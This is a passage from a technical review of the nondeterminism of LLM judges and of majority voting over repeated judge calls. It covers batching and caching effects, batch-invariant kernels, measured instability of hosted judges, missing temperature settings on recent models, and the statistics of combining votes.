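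Two experiments support this explanation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with greedy decoding in five batch settings. In a batch of eight, the output diverged at the 58th token from the output of the prompt run alone. In batches of 32 and 128, and among 128 mixed requests, the output matched the one from the prompt run alone. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change an output but not how often. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated greedy requests 20 times each in 12 conditions. Each condition produced only one distinct text when the requests ran alone, but four of the 12 produced more than one when the server was handling other traffic.

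Caching is another source of variation besides batching. Servers often save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, as prompts to the same judge usually do. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone, which ruled out any effect from batching with other requests. Even then, reusing saved work changes how many of a prompt's tokens the model processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic. A judge's first call could therefore differ from its later ones.

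Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks. If an expert can accept only a limited number of tokens per batch, other people's requests in the same batch can affect which expert handles the judge's tokens. Ayyagari credits a 2023 blog post by Chann with first proposing this explanation for GPT-4's varying answers. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it on a closed model.

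Hardware differences may also change the verdict. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, point out that a provider may send two identical calls to different servers whose processors handle floating-point numbers slightly differently.

Control over the server can matter more than the temperature. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test at temperature 1.0 with a fixed random seed, which should make the software draw the same tokens each time. All 34 repeated calls reproduced the original output exactly on a server the researchers controlled, but none of four did on a hosted service. Four calls are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed, though a customer could not tell whether it had.

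### How one changed token alters a verdict

When a judge writes a rationale before its verdict, each word it generates depends on the words before it, so a small early difference can change the verdict. Suppose the rationale on the bridge item begins with "The article", and the next words could be "says that cars came in spring 1933" or "doesn't rule out earlier cars". If the first words of these two continuations have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can determine which one the judge writes, and two calls with the same prompt can diverge. The first continuation leads naturally to "Yes" and the second to "No". When the judge generates its verdict, the scores of "Yes" and "No" may be far apart in both calls, with "Yes" higher in one and "No" higher in the other.

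Longer rationales have more tokens that could change. If each of 200 tokens had one chance in a thousand of changing, about 18% of calls would contain at least one change. Most of these changes would be harmless, such as "since" instead of "because".

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports two runs of the same greedy evaluation on each of four versions of a model. For each version, at most one answer in 100 was identical in both runs. The answers that differed typically began with 390 to 522 identical characters, then diverged, as they would if a single token had changed partway through. The ranking of the four versions by number of unsafe answers also changed between runs.

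A changed text usually still leads to the same conclusion. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured this on tasks that a fixed program could grade, so all the variation came from the model's answers. Restarting the server between two greedy runs changed 24.56% of the texts, 3.01% of the final answers and 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same requests in a different order changed slightly more of each. Fewer grades than answers changed because a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

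*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Only 12% to 58% of responses were identical between greedy runs, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. The changes in the two directions nearly canceled out, so the overall results barely changed.

These experiments tested models that answer questions, not judges. But a judge that writes a rationale produces text in the same way, so its text probably also changes much more often than its verdict. If so, comparing its full outputs would make it look much less reliable than it is.

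### Batch-invariant inference

A server can avoid much of this variation by always adding a request's numbers in the same order, whatever other requests share its batch. Kernels, the small GPU programs that perform each operation, are called batch-invariant if they do this. He and colleagues proposed using batch-invariant kernels throughout a model, and two widely used open-source serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on the idea.

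vLLM's batch-invariant mode has worked in the tests so far. *Exact on Paper* found that with the mode on, neither restarting the server nor reordering the requests changed any of the texts.

A fixed method is slower because it can't adjust how it splits the work to suit the size of the batch, as ordinary kernels do. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% in throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. Other users' requests can slow down too. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which ten ordinary requests together ran at 845 tokens per second. Adding one request that required repeatable output forced the whole batch to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

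Newer methods produce repeatable results with less slowdown. *CoRun* pads batches to fixed shapes, because most fast kernels give a token the same result anywhere within a batch of a given shape. This lets it keep most of the fast kernels. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. Results vary because the serving software picks a different kernel, or different settings for one, depending on the batch. Their system fixes only the few values that affect this choice. They report that each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. If other groups confirm this, speed would no longer be a good reason to avoid repeatable judging on one's own servers.

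However, batch invariance doesn't make two kinds of processor agree, and at higher temperatures the software still needs a fixed seed. Customers of a hosted model can't switch it on themselves. It also doesn't make the verdict on a close call more likely to be right. With scores of 2.00 and 1.98, the judge would return the same verdict every time, so repeating the call would no longer reveal that the item was close, but a trivial change to the prompt could still reverse the verdict.

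### How much variation remains in hosted judges

Lowering the temperature makes judges more consistent. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores followed the intended ranking of the responses equally well at all three temperatures (correlation about 0.88), so lowering the temperature didn't make the judge more accurate. Norman and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which judges returned the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at 1.

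Judges differ in how much their verdicts vary at temperature zero. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two responses was safer, using 2,303 pairs on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. They repeated the task at temperature zero because people tend to run LLM judges once and assume they are consistent. Most models' verdicts changed almost not at all between runs. The exceptions were Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with changes of 3.1% to 5.7%. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini were more consistent than their larger counterparts, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily more consistent.

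Ayyagari, who works at Google, examined the question in more detail in 2026. The study ran four judges at temperature zero through Google's cloud platform: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judged the same set of answers from ten models ten times, so only the judges could vary. The answers came from three benchmarks: Arena-Hard; AlpacaEval 2, which has the same design with 805 prompts; and MT-Bench, where the judge scores single answers from 1 to 10.

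The table gives the pairwise disagreement for Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, first over all items and then over only the items on which the judge ever changed its verdict. For MT-Bench, it shows how often two runs disagreed about which of two models scored higher, or whether the models tied, on the first question of each conversation. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Arena-Hard: all items | Arena-Hard: items that changed | AlpacaEval 2: all items | AlpacaEval 2: items that changed | MT-Bench |
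|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 39.6 | 5.29 | 39.1 | 5.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 34.0 | 0.24 | 35.1 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 37.8 | 9.71 | 40.3 | 12.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | 39.8 | – | – | 14.71 |

Sonnet 4.6 has no AlpacaEval figures because Ayyagari stopped that run early to save money.

A judge's overall disagreement rate is the share of items on which its verdict ever changes between runs, multiplied by the average disagreement on those items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict changed on 12.5% of the comparisons, and two runs disagreed on 39.6% of these, which gives an overall rate of about 4.9%. Haiku's disagreement was similar on the items where its verdict changed, but there were only about 19 of these out of 5,000. Most of the difference between the judges therefore comes from how many items have verdicts that change.

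The 40% on wavering items depends partly on the judge and partly on the number of runs. Ten runs that split nine to one have a pairwise disagreement of 20%, and a five-five split has 56%. If every split from one-nine to nine-one were equally common, the average would be 40.7%, close to what Ayyagari found. The corresponding average is 50% with five runs and 36.8% with 20. The figure still carries some information about the judge, because a judge whose wavering items all had a single dissenting run out of ten would score only 20%. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, just 26% of the wavering items were like that and about half were split three to seven or closer, so many of them really are close calls for the judge.

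A preference for the first or second position does not seem to explain why the verdicts vary. When Ayyagari swapped the two answers in a pilot with 80 prompts, Haiku's disagreement went from 2.86% to 2.89%. However, the answers came from models of clearly different quality, and position tends to matter more when answers are close in quality.

In the pilot, about 24% of Gemini's verdicts were unreadable because the judge repeated itself until it ran out of space. Temperature zero makes such loops more likely because the model always chooses the most probable token, and Ayyagari had also limited Gemini to the smallest reasoning budget it accepts. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem in the main study.

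### What the variation does to a ranking

Verdicts on individual items changed, but Gemini's overall rankings were mostly stable. In Ayyagari's ten runs, the sets of top one, three and five models never changed, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Two nearly tied Llama models swapped places on AlpacaEval in four of the ten runs. The Sonnet judges were less steady. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in more than half of the comparisons between runs. Even Haiku's top five changed in at least 36% of comparisons, because two models at the boundary were so close that a few changed verdicts could swap them.

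Ayyagari then asked how many neighboring ranks a benchmark can reliably distinguish with a limited set of prompts and usually one verdict for each. The analysis drew new sets of prompts at random from the existing ones 20,000 times, picked one of the ten verdicts for each prompt, and recalculated the scores. A pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of these samples. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval were unresolved.

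Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. When Ayyagari replaced each prompt's single verdict with the average of all ten, which removes most of the run-to-run variation, the counts for Gemini stayed at six and four. Across all the judges and both benchmarks, run-to-run variation added at most one unresolved pair. With the prompts held fixed, this variation alone still left three of Gemini's nine Arena-Hard pairs unresolved, but the choice of prompts had already made most of those pairs uncertain.

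For a model that wins half its comparisons on 500 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts is roughly √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. A pairwise disagreement of 4.94% between repeated verdicts corresponds to an average variance of about 0.025 per verdict, which adds a standard error of about √(0.025 / 500), or 0.7 points. Asking the judge again reduces only the smaller error, so more prompts are needed to reduce the larger one.

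Changing the judge also had more effect than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them.

The study doesn't establish what caused the variation. Ayyagari had no access to the servers, and treats batching, expert routing and hardware differences as hypotheses. The measured rates of variation may also be too low, because a provider can cache a response and return it when it receives the same prompt again. Every judge showed some variation, so the platform can't have done this every time, but it may have done it sometimes. If it did so more often for Haiku, caching could explain part of Haiku's apparent stability. Repeating the study on another platform with caching switched off would help show whether caching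 affected the results.

### Hard legal questions

To get questions that were likely to be close calls, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions by US federal appeals courts in which one of the judges dissented. They had a model summarize the facts of each case and the best arguments for both sides, using new names. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question at temperature zero. At least one of the 20 answers differed from the others on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

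These percentages are comparable to Ayyagari's share of wavering items, not to the pairwise disagreement, and they grow with the number of calls. If a model has a 5% chance of giving the less likely answer on each call, 20 calls will include both answers about 64% of the time, but two calls will disagree less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions on which only one or two of the 20 answers differed. Even so, the percentages are high for models with randomness turned off.

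A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently. This is consistent with a rationale that takes a different direction early but remains reasonable. It also suggests that an LLM judge shouldn't be expected to repeat its verdict on some items, since the human judges were split too.

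The three models were unstable on largely different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three, though that is more than the roughly 11.5 expected if instability were independent across models. So a question that looks stable with one judge may be unstable with another.

### When nobody sets the temperature

Some evaluations run at a high temperature by accident. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined AI testing software that Japan's AI Safety Institute released in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). The software uses an LLM judge to decide whether an answer passes a safety test, but its code never set a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on some borderline items reached about 50%, close to the maximum for a pass/fail verdict.

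Setting the temperature to zero made verdicts more stable, but some still changed between runs. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One or two of the seven borderline items still changed even with top_k set to 1, which forces greedy decoding by allowing only the most probable token. Tamba chose items near the boundary between pass and fail, so the result doesn't mean that 14% to 29% of all safety verdicts are unstable. But if a company uses a single run to decide whether to release a model, a chance verdict on one borderline item could change the decision.

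Researchers also sometimes leave a judge's temperature unset. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) studied how temperature affects whether models refuse harmful requests. Its main judge ran at temperature zero, but a second judge, used to check the results, ran at its provider's default of 1.0 because nobody had set a value. The paper at least reports this. If a description of a judge gives no temperature, readers should assume the provider's default, not zero.

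### Models without a temperature setting

Developers can't set the temperature to zero on some recent models. According to Tamba, Anthropic has dropped the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's guide, reports that Opus 4.7 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. According to the guide, Anthropic says that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

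OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature either, but that requests with the setting still go through and the setting has no effect. A developer could therefore set temperature to 0 in the code, report it in a paper, and get ordinary sampling without seeing an error.

OpenAI's reasoning models have similar restrictions. GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature only when its reasoning effort was set to "none". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from "low" to "max", but no "none". LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to different providers, warns that OpenAI rejects requests to this model that include a temperature. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of zero, so *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) had to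 leave the setting out for it.

These models instead offer an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers can't turn off that model's reasoning and should use effort to control its depth. Effort is not a substitute for temperature because it changes how much text the model writes, not how the software chooses each token. Lower effort leaves fewer places where two calls can diverge, but more reasoning may lead both calls to the same conclusion. Ayyagari raises both possibilities for Gemini's reasoning budget but did not test which effect is larger.

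Opus 5.5 also rejects forced tool use, which Ayyagari used to make the Claude judges return verdicts in a fixed format. Anthropic recommends its structured outputs feature instead. Anyone repeating the study on this model would have to change how the judge reports its verdict, so they couldn't be sure that a difference in stability came from the model.

"Low temperature" therefore has no exact meaning for a judge built on such a model. The closest equivalent is to keep the model version, prompt, output format and effort level constant, then run fresh repeats to measure how much the verdicts vary. The variation may be small, and a reasoning model sampling at full temperature can evidently be steadier than an older model at zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested OpenAI's o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1.0, on 50 of their legal questions and found it unstable on 28% of them. GPT-4o, at temperature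 zero, was unstable on 43% of the full set. The comparison is reasonably fair because they chose the 50 questions to cover the whole range of GPT-4o's stability, although the sample is small.

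## What a majority vote over repeated judgments computes

A majority vote over fresh repeated calls returns the judge's most common verdict more often than a single call does, so the result is more stable. It is more accurate only if that verdict tends to be right, and the votes can't show whether it does.

### The procedure

The user chooses the judge, prompt, settings, number of votes n and tie rule in advance. With two possible verdicts, n should be odd. The steps are then:

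1. Send the same prompt n times, each time in a new conversation and without a fixed random seed.
2. Read the verdict from each reply, and set aside any reply without a readable one.
3. Count the votes for each verdict.
4. Return the verdict with the most votes. If two or more share the highest count, apply the tie rule.
5. Report the counts with the winner, for example "Yes, 9 votes of 11, none unreadable".

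The new conversations and the lack of a fixed seed make each vote a separate draw from the verdict distribution.

Using an even number of votes wastes a call. If a coin toss settles ties, four votes return the modal verdict exactly as often as three, and 12 as often as 11.

### How often the vote returns the modal verdict

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each call returns the modal one with probability 0.8. With three calls, all three return the modal verdict with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. Exactly two calls can return it in three ways, since the dissenting vote may come first, second or third, and each way has probability 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128. The majority vote therefore returns the modal verdict with probability 0.512 + 3 × 0.128 = 0.896.

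For any odd n, the same reasoning gives the binomial formula

P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n calls return the modal verdict.

| One call (p) | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.9997 |

On the bridge item, where p is 0.9, a majority vote over 11 judgments would return "No" about once in 3,400 votes. On an item with p = 0.55, it would still return the less likely verdict more than a third of the time, so voting is least effective on the items whose verdicts vary most.

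Two extra votes can change the winner only if the lead is a single vote. If a verdict has probability p on each vote, going from an odd number of votes n to n + 2 changes its probability of winning by C(n, (n + 1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2) × (2p − 1). The last factor is only 0.1 when p is 0.55, and it is negative when p is below one half.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and repeated calls

People who argue for voting usually cite a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If each voter is right independently of the others, with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

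Condorcet's theorem uses the same arithmetic as the table, but its p is the probability of the *correct* verdict. Repeated calls to a judge show only how often it returns each verdict, so finding this p also requires a reference label.

The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. A factual check usually has one, but a choice between two good essays may not. According to the encyclopedia, the real difficulty in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. The bridge prompt has this problem too, because it doesn't specify how strictly to read "supported", so a vote can only show which reading the judge uses most often.

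Repeated calls to an LLM judge satisfy the assumption of equal competence better than human juries do. Adding weaker members can make a human jury less accurate, but the 11th call to a judge is as likely to be correct as the first if the model, prompt and settings stay the same. A provider's update partway through the calls would break this assumption, and differences between servers might break it slightly.

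The other two assumptions are harder to satisfy. A judge that is right on most items in a benchmark can still be right less than half the time on some of them. The calls don't affect one another, but their errors may be strongly correlated.

### When the judge is usually wrong

If a judge is right 40% of the time on a yes/no item, its most common verdict is wrong, and adding votes makes the majority verdict more stable but less accurate. The majority is right 35% of the time with three votes, 32% with five, 25% with 11, and about 2% with 101.

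*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that if each of n votes is right with probability p below one half, the majority is right with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²), which approaches zero as n grows. If p is above one half, a bound of the same form applies to the probability that the majority is wrong. These bounds are loose when n is small. At p = 0.8 and n = 11, the bound on the error is 14%, but the exact error is 1.2%.

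More votes can lower accuracy across a benchmark even when the judge is usually right. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on each of 80 ordinary items and 25% of the time on each of 20 misleading ones, perhaps because the same trick of wording tends to mislead it. With one call per item, its accuracy is 81%. A majority of 11 votes is right almost every time on the ordinary items but only 3.4% of the time on the misleading ones, which lowers accuracy to 80.7%.

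Voting still makes this judge far more consistent. Two single calls disagree on about 15% of the items on average, while two separate majority votes, each over 11 calls, disagree on 1.3%. Someone who looked only at repeatability would think the judge had improved a great deal.

### Independent calls can have correlated errors

If the judge had been right with probability 0.81 on every item, a majority vote over 11 independent judgments would have raised its accuracy to 99.1%. Its actual accuracy was 18 points lower because the probability of being right differs between items.

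The 11 calls in this example are independent on any one item. If we know that an item is misleading, a wrong first vote doesn't change the 75% probability that the second is wrong. If we pick an item at random and don't know its type, the first vote has a 19% probability of being wrong. When it is wrong, the item is probably misleading, so the probability that the second vote is wrong rises from 19% to 60%. Across the benchmark, errors in votes on the same item are therefore correlated, because those votes share the same p.

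The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise warns that human voters who rely on the same misleading witness tend to make the same error, even when a secret ballot prevents their votes from influencing one another. Repeated calls to one judge also have common causes, including the model's weights, the prompt and the text of the item.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty write that errors in separately generated judgments are "guaranteed to be uncorrelated". This is reasonable for what they measure, which is how far each verdict differs from the judge's own underlying judgment. It doesn't hold for errors relative to the truth, which are the errors that matter for Condorcet's theorem.

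Applying the theorem separately to each item doesn't help either. The independence assumption becomes plausible, but the judge must then be right more than half the time on every item, including the misleading ones. The encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

A later version of the theorem still assumes that votes are independent given the circumstances, but requires only that voters tend to be competent. This means a voter's probability of being correct must be at least as likely to lie a given amount above one half as the same amount below it. Accuracy then increases with the number of votes, but approaches a limit that is usually below 1. For a benchmark, the limit is the share of items with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half. The invented benchmark's limit is 80%, but it fails the new requirement because no items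 at 0.75 balance those at 0.25, so its accuracy can fall toward the limit instead of rising.

Real judges also gain less from voting than Condorcet's theorem suggests. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, a task similar to the bridge item. They ran each judge three times and took the majority vote. The table compares the results with a rough prediction, 3p² − 2p³, which treats all items as equally hard and the votes as independent. The figures are percent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

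| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three | Prediction for equal items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8 | 72.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

Voting improved all three judges, so it presumably corrected more verdicts than it spoiled. But the gains were only 1.2 to 2.5 points, compared with a predicted 4.4 to 9.6. Qwen3 had the largest predicted gain and the smallest actual one. It was also the most consistent judge between runs, which means many of its errors probably recurred in all three runs.

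### The effective number of votes

Statisticians often summarize correlation with an effective number of independent votes. If n votes have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, this number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent votes has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one vote. Positive correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors that occur together don't cancel out. With n = 11 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of independent votes is 11/6, or about 1.8. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at the same correlation even a thousand votes would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

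When repeated calls are independent given the item, ρ is the variance of p across items divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. In the invented benchmark, this is 0.0784 / 0.1539, or about 0.51. For a randomly chosen item, the share of correct votes among 11 therefore varies about as much as it would with 1.8 independent votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine different models that classified how two sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The formula works best when all pairs of voters are about equally correlated, so Kohli also used a method that doesn't assume this and got 2.16. Errors from repeated calls to one judge are equally correlated by design, but the correlation is probably stronger than among nine different models.

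The effective number of votes describes the spread of the average vote, while the majority verdict depends on which side of one half that average falls. A majority of 11 votes with an effective number of 1.8 therefore need not have the same accuracy as a majority of about two independent votes. Suppose a judge is always right on half of the items and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 80% and ρ is 0.25, so the effective number can't exceed four. A majority of four independent votes at 80% accuracy would be right 89.6% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. But the accuracy of this judge's majority approaches 100% as votes are added, because its most likely verdict is right on every item.

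The effect of correlation therefore depends on p. If p stays above one half on every item, correlation only slows the majority's approach to full accuracy. If p is below one half on some items, more votes can't remove the errors on those items. Aksu proves that shared causes of error keep the error of a large vote from falling to zero exactly when they can push the voters' accuracy below chance. The effective number alone doesn't show which case applies.

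The formula also describes votes on items picked at random, not votes on one particular item. 11 independent calls count as a full 11 votes for estimating how often the judge says "Yes" about the bridge.

### More than two verdicts

When a judge can choose among three or more verdicts, the most frequent one may have fewer than half the votes. Selecting it is then a plurality vote, although papers on LLM judges often call this a majority vote too. Repeated voting helps in this case if the correct verdict is more probable than each of the others, even if its probability is below one half.

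Suppose a judge is right 40% of the time and returns each of two wrong verdicts 30% of the time. With random tie-breaking, a vote of three is right 42% of the time and a vote of 11 about 50%. Enough votes would bring this close to 100%. If the wrong verdicts were all the same, a vote of 11 would be right only 25% of the time.

How quickly the vote converges depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the two most likely verdicts. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with M possible verdicts, a vote of n independent draws returns the modal verdict with probability at least 1 − (M − 1)exp(−nγ²/2). The proof also covers repeated sampling from one model at a fixed temperature. In the example, γ is 0.1, and at 11 votes the bound is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is mainly useful for showing that the vote eventually settles on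 the modal verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

### Ties and unreadable replies

With three possible verdicts, an odd number of votes can still end in a tie, because three calls can return A, B and "tie" once each. This matters in practice, since Haldar and Hockenmaier found that on a benchmark with these verdicts, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

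A tied vote is different from a vote for "tie". Suppose 11 calls return five votes for A, five for B and one for "tie". Picking randomly between the leaders will produce a winner, although the judge has no overall preference. The median is an alternative, and here it gives "tie", which is the sixth of the 11 verdicts when they are ordered from A through "tie" to B. The median makes sense only when the verdicts have an order, which labels such as three kinds of policy violation do not.

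The tie rule shouldn't always favor the same label. Kohli breaks ties with a number computed from the item and its votes, so the choice is arbitrary but repeatable. Only 0.4% to 1.1% of items were tied. Using extra information to break ties doesn't always work better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5.2's scores were tied 24.8% of the time. Adding other variables improved one measure of success but reduced how often the judge correctly identified the better response in a pair.

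Unreadable replies can change which verdict wins. Suppose a judge concludes "No" on 55% of calls and "Yes" on 45%, but a third of its "No" replies reach the length limit before stating a verdict. Readable "No" replies then make up about 37% of all calls and readable "Yes" replies 45%, so a vote over many calls will return "Yes". Retrying until every reply is readable doesn't help, because the retries lose "No" verdicts in the same way.

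Researchers handle unreadable replies in different ways. Kohli assigned them random labels, which could hardly have affected the results because they made up less than 0.1% of the total. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty put them all in one extra category, and note that this makes the judge look more consistent than it is. A user can check whether the result would change if all the unreadable replies had gone to the runner-up. If it would, the vote is inconclusive for that item.

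### When to keep the vote share

A majority vote produces the same verdict from a 6–5 split as from an 11–0 split, although the two splits give quite different estimates of how often the judge returns that verdict.

Majority voting can change the win rate when a benchmark averages over items. If a judge prefers one model's answer to the baseline's with probability 0.6 on every prompt, averaging the vote shares gives an expected win rate of 60%, the same as with single verdicts. Taking the majority of 11 verdicts on each prompt before averaging raises the expected win rate to 75%, and with enough votes it would approach 100%. The higher win rate could be right if the model really is slightly better on every prompt, but it isn't comparable with a win rate from single verdicts. For a leaderboard, the vote share is usually the safer choice.

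The share can also indicate which verdicts to trust. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for independent voters who are each right with the same known probability p. If the winner leads by d votes, it is correct with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). With 14 voters at p = 0.7, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. A 2–0 vote is as reliable as an 8–6 vote because the probability depends only on the lead, not on the number of voters.

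This doesn't carry over directly to repeated calls, because an item's p is unknown and the split is evidence about it. In the invented benchmark, nearly all 6–5 splits come from the misleading items, so the winner of such a split is right only 25% of the time. The winner of a unanimous vote is right 98% of the time. Sending close votes to a human would work well there. But if the judge were wrong 99% of the time on the misleading items instead of 75%, this would miss most of the errors, because the votes on those items would usually be unanimous too.

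When one kind of error does more harm than the other, a threshold other than one half may be better. Suppose a safety judge calls a dangerous post unsafe on 30% of calls. A majority vote over 11 calls would block it only 8% of the time, which is worse than a single call. Blocking any post that gets at least two "unsafe" votes would catch it 89% of the time, but would also raise more false alarms. A harmless post that the judge calls unsafe on 5% of calls would be blocked 10% of the time. The best threshold also depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows with a model fitted to votes from 28 language models.

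### When to average the scores

Numerical scores have an order, and a majority vote ignores it. Suppose a judge gives one essay a 4 on half the calls, a 5 on 45% and a 3 on 5%. It gives a second essay a 4 on half the calls, a 3 on 45% and a 5 on 5%. The most frequent score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang and colleagues found that such ties account for most of the average score's advantage over the most probable score. When judges scored two answers separately from 1 to 9, the most probable scores were tied for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. On those pairs, the average scores identified the better answer with 72% and 69% accuracy, respectively, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the remaining pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. A finer scale from 1 to 99 reduced ties for other methods, but not consistently for the most probable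 score.

Wang and colleagues also tested when to combine verdicts from the two orders of a pair. With Llama 3.1 8B and the option of a tie, accuracy was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. The same reasoning suggests pooling repeated votes from both orders before choosing a winner. If A gets 10 of 11 votes when it comes first and 5 of 11 when it comes second, the two majorities disagree and cancel out, but A wins the pooled count 15 to 7.

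These results come from token probabilities rather than repeated calls. Wang and colleagues did not test averages over many runs with written reasoning. But the average score over repeated calls estimates the same kind of quantity, and users can compute it even when a provider hides the probabilities.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores computed from a judge's whole distribution usually outperformed single outputs. The paper introduced a system that combines several judges' distributions, with different weights for each item. The system beat the best single judge in 12 of 16 test settings, but the best way of combining scores depended on the task and the judges.

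*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ways of combining scores from reworded prompts on three datasets. The most frequent score correlated with human scores at 0.44 to 0.47, and the average at 0.54 to 0.55. A third rule, which kept an item only if more than half of the prompts agreed on its score, did best at 0.55 to 0.63. But this rule discards the items the prompts disagree on, which are probably harder. On two of the three datasets, using the average for only those items gave a lower correlation than using it for all items.

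An average can be a poor summary. It treats the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 as equal, though they may not be equal on the grading scale. If a judge gives an answer a 1 on half the calls and a 5 on the rest, perhaps because the instructions can be read in two ways, the average is 3, a score that no call returned. The count of each score would show the split, and a clearer prompt might remove it.

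## Voting at temperature zero compared with voting at higher temperatures

A majority vote can only change a verdict if some of the calls disagree. At temperature zero, most repeated calls return the same verdict, and the few differences come from small numerical variations between calls, so voting does little more than remove those differences. At higher temperatures, the judge's reasoning also varies between calls, and a vote combines the resulting verdicts. The combined verdict may be better or worse than the one at temperature zero.

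### Three lines of reasoning

Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and writes a rationale before its verdict. At temperature 1, it praises A's completeness with probability 0.4 and then chooses A. It points out a factual error in A with probability 0.3 and objects to A's format with probability 0.3, and in both cases it then chooses B.

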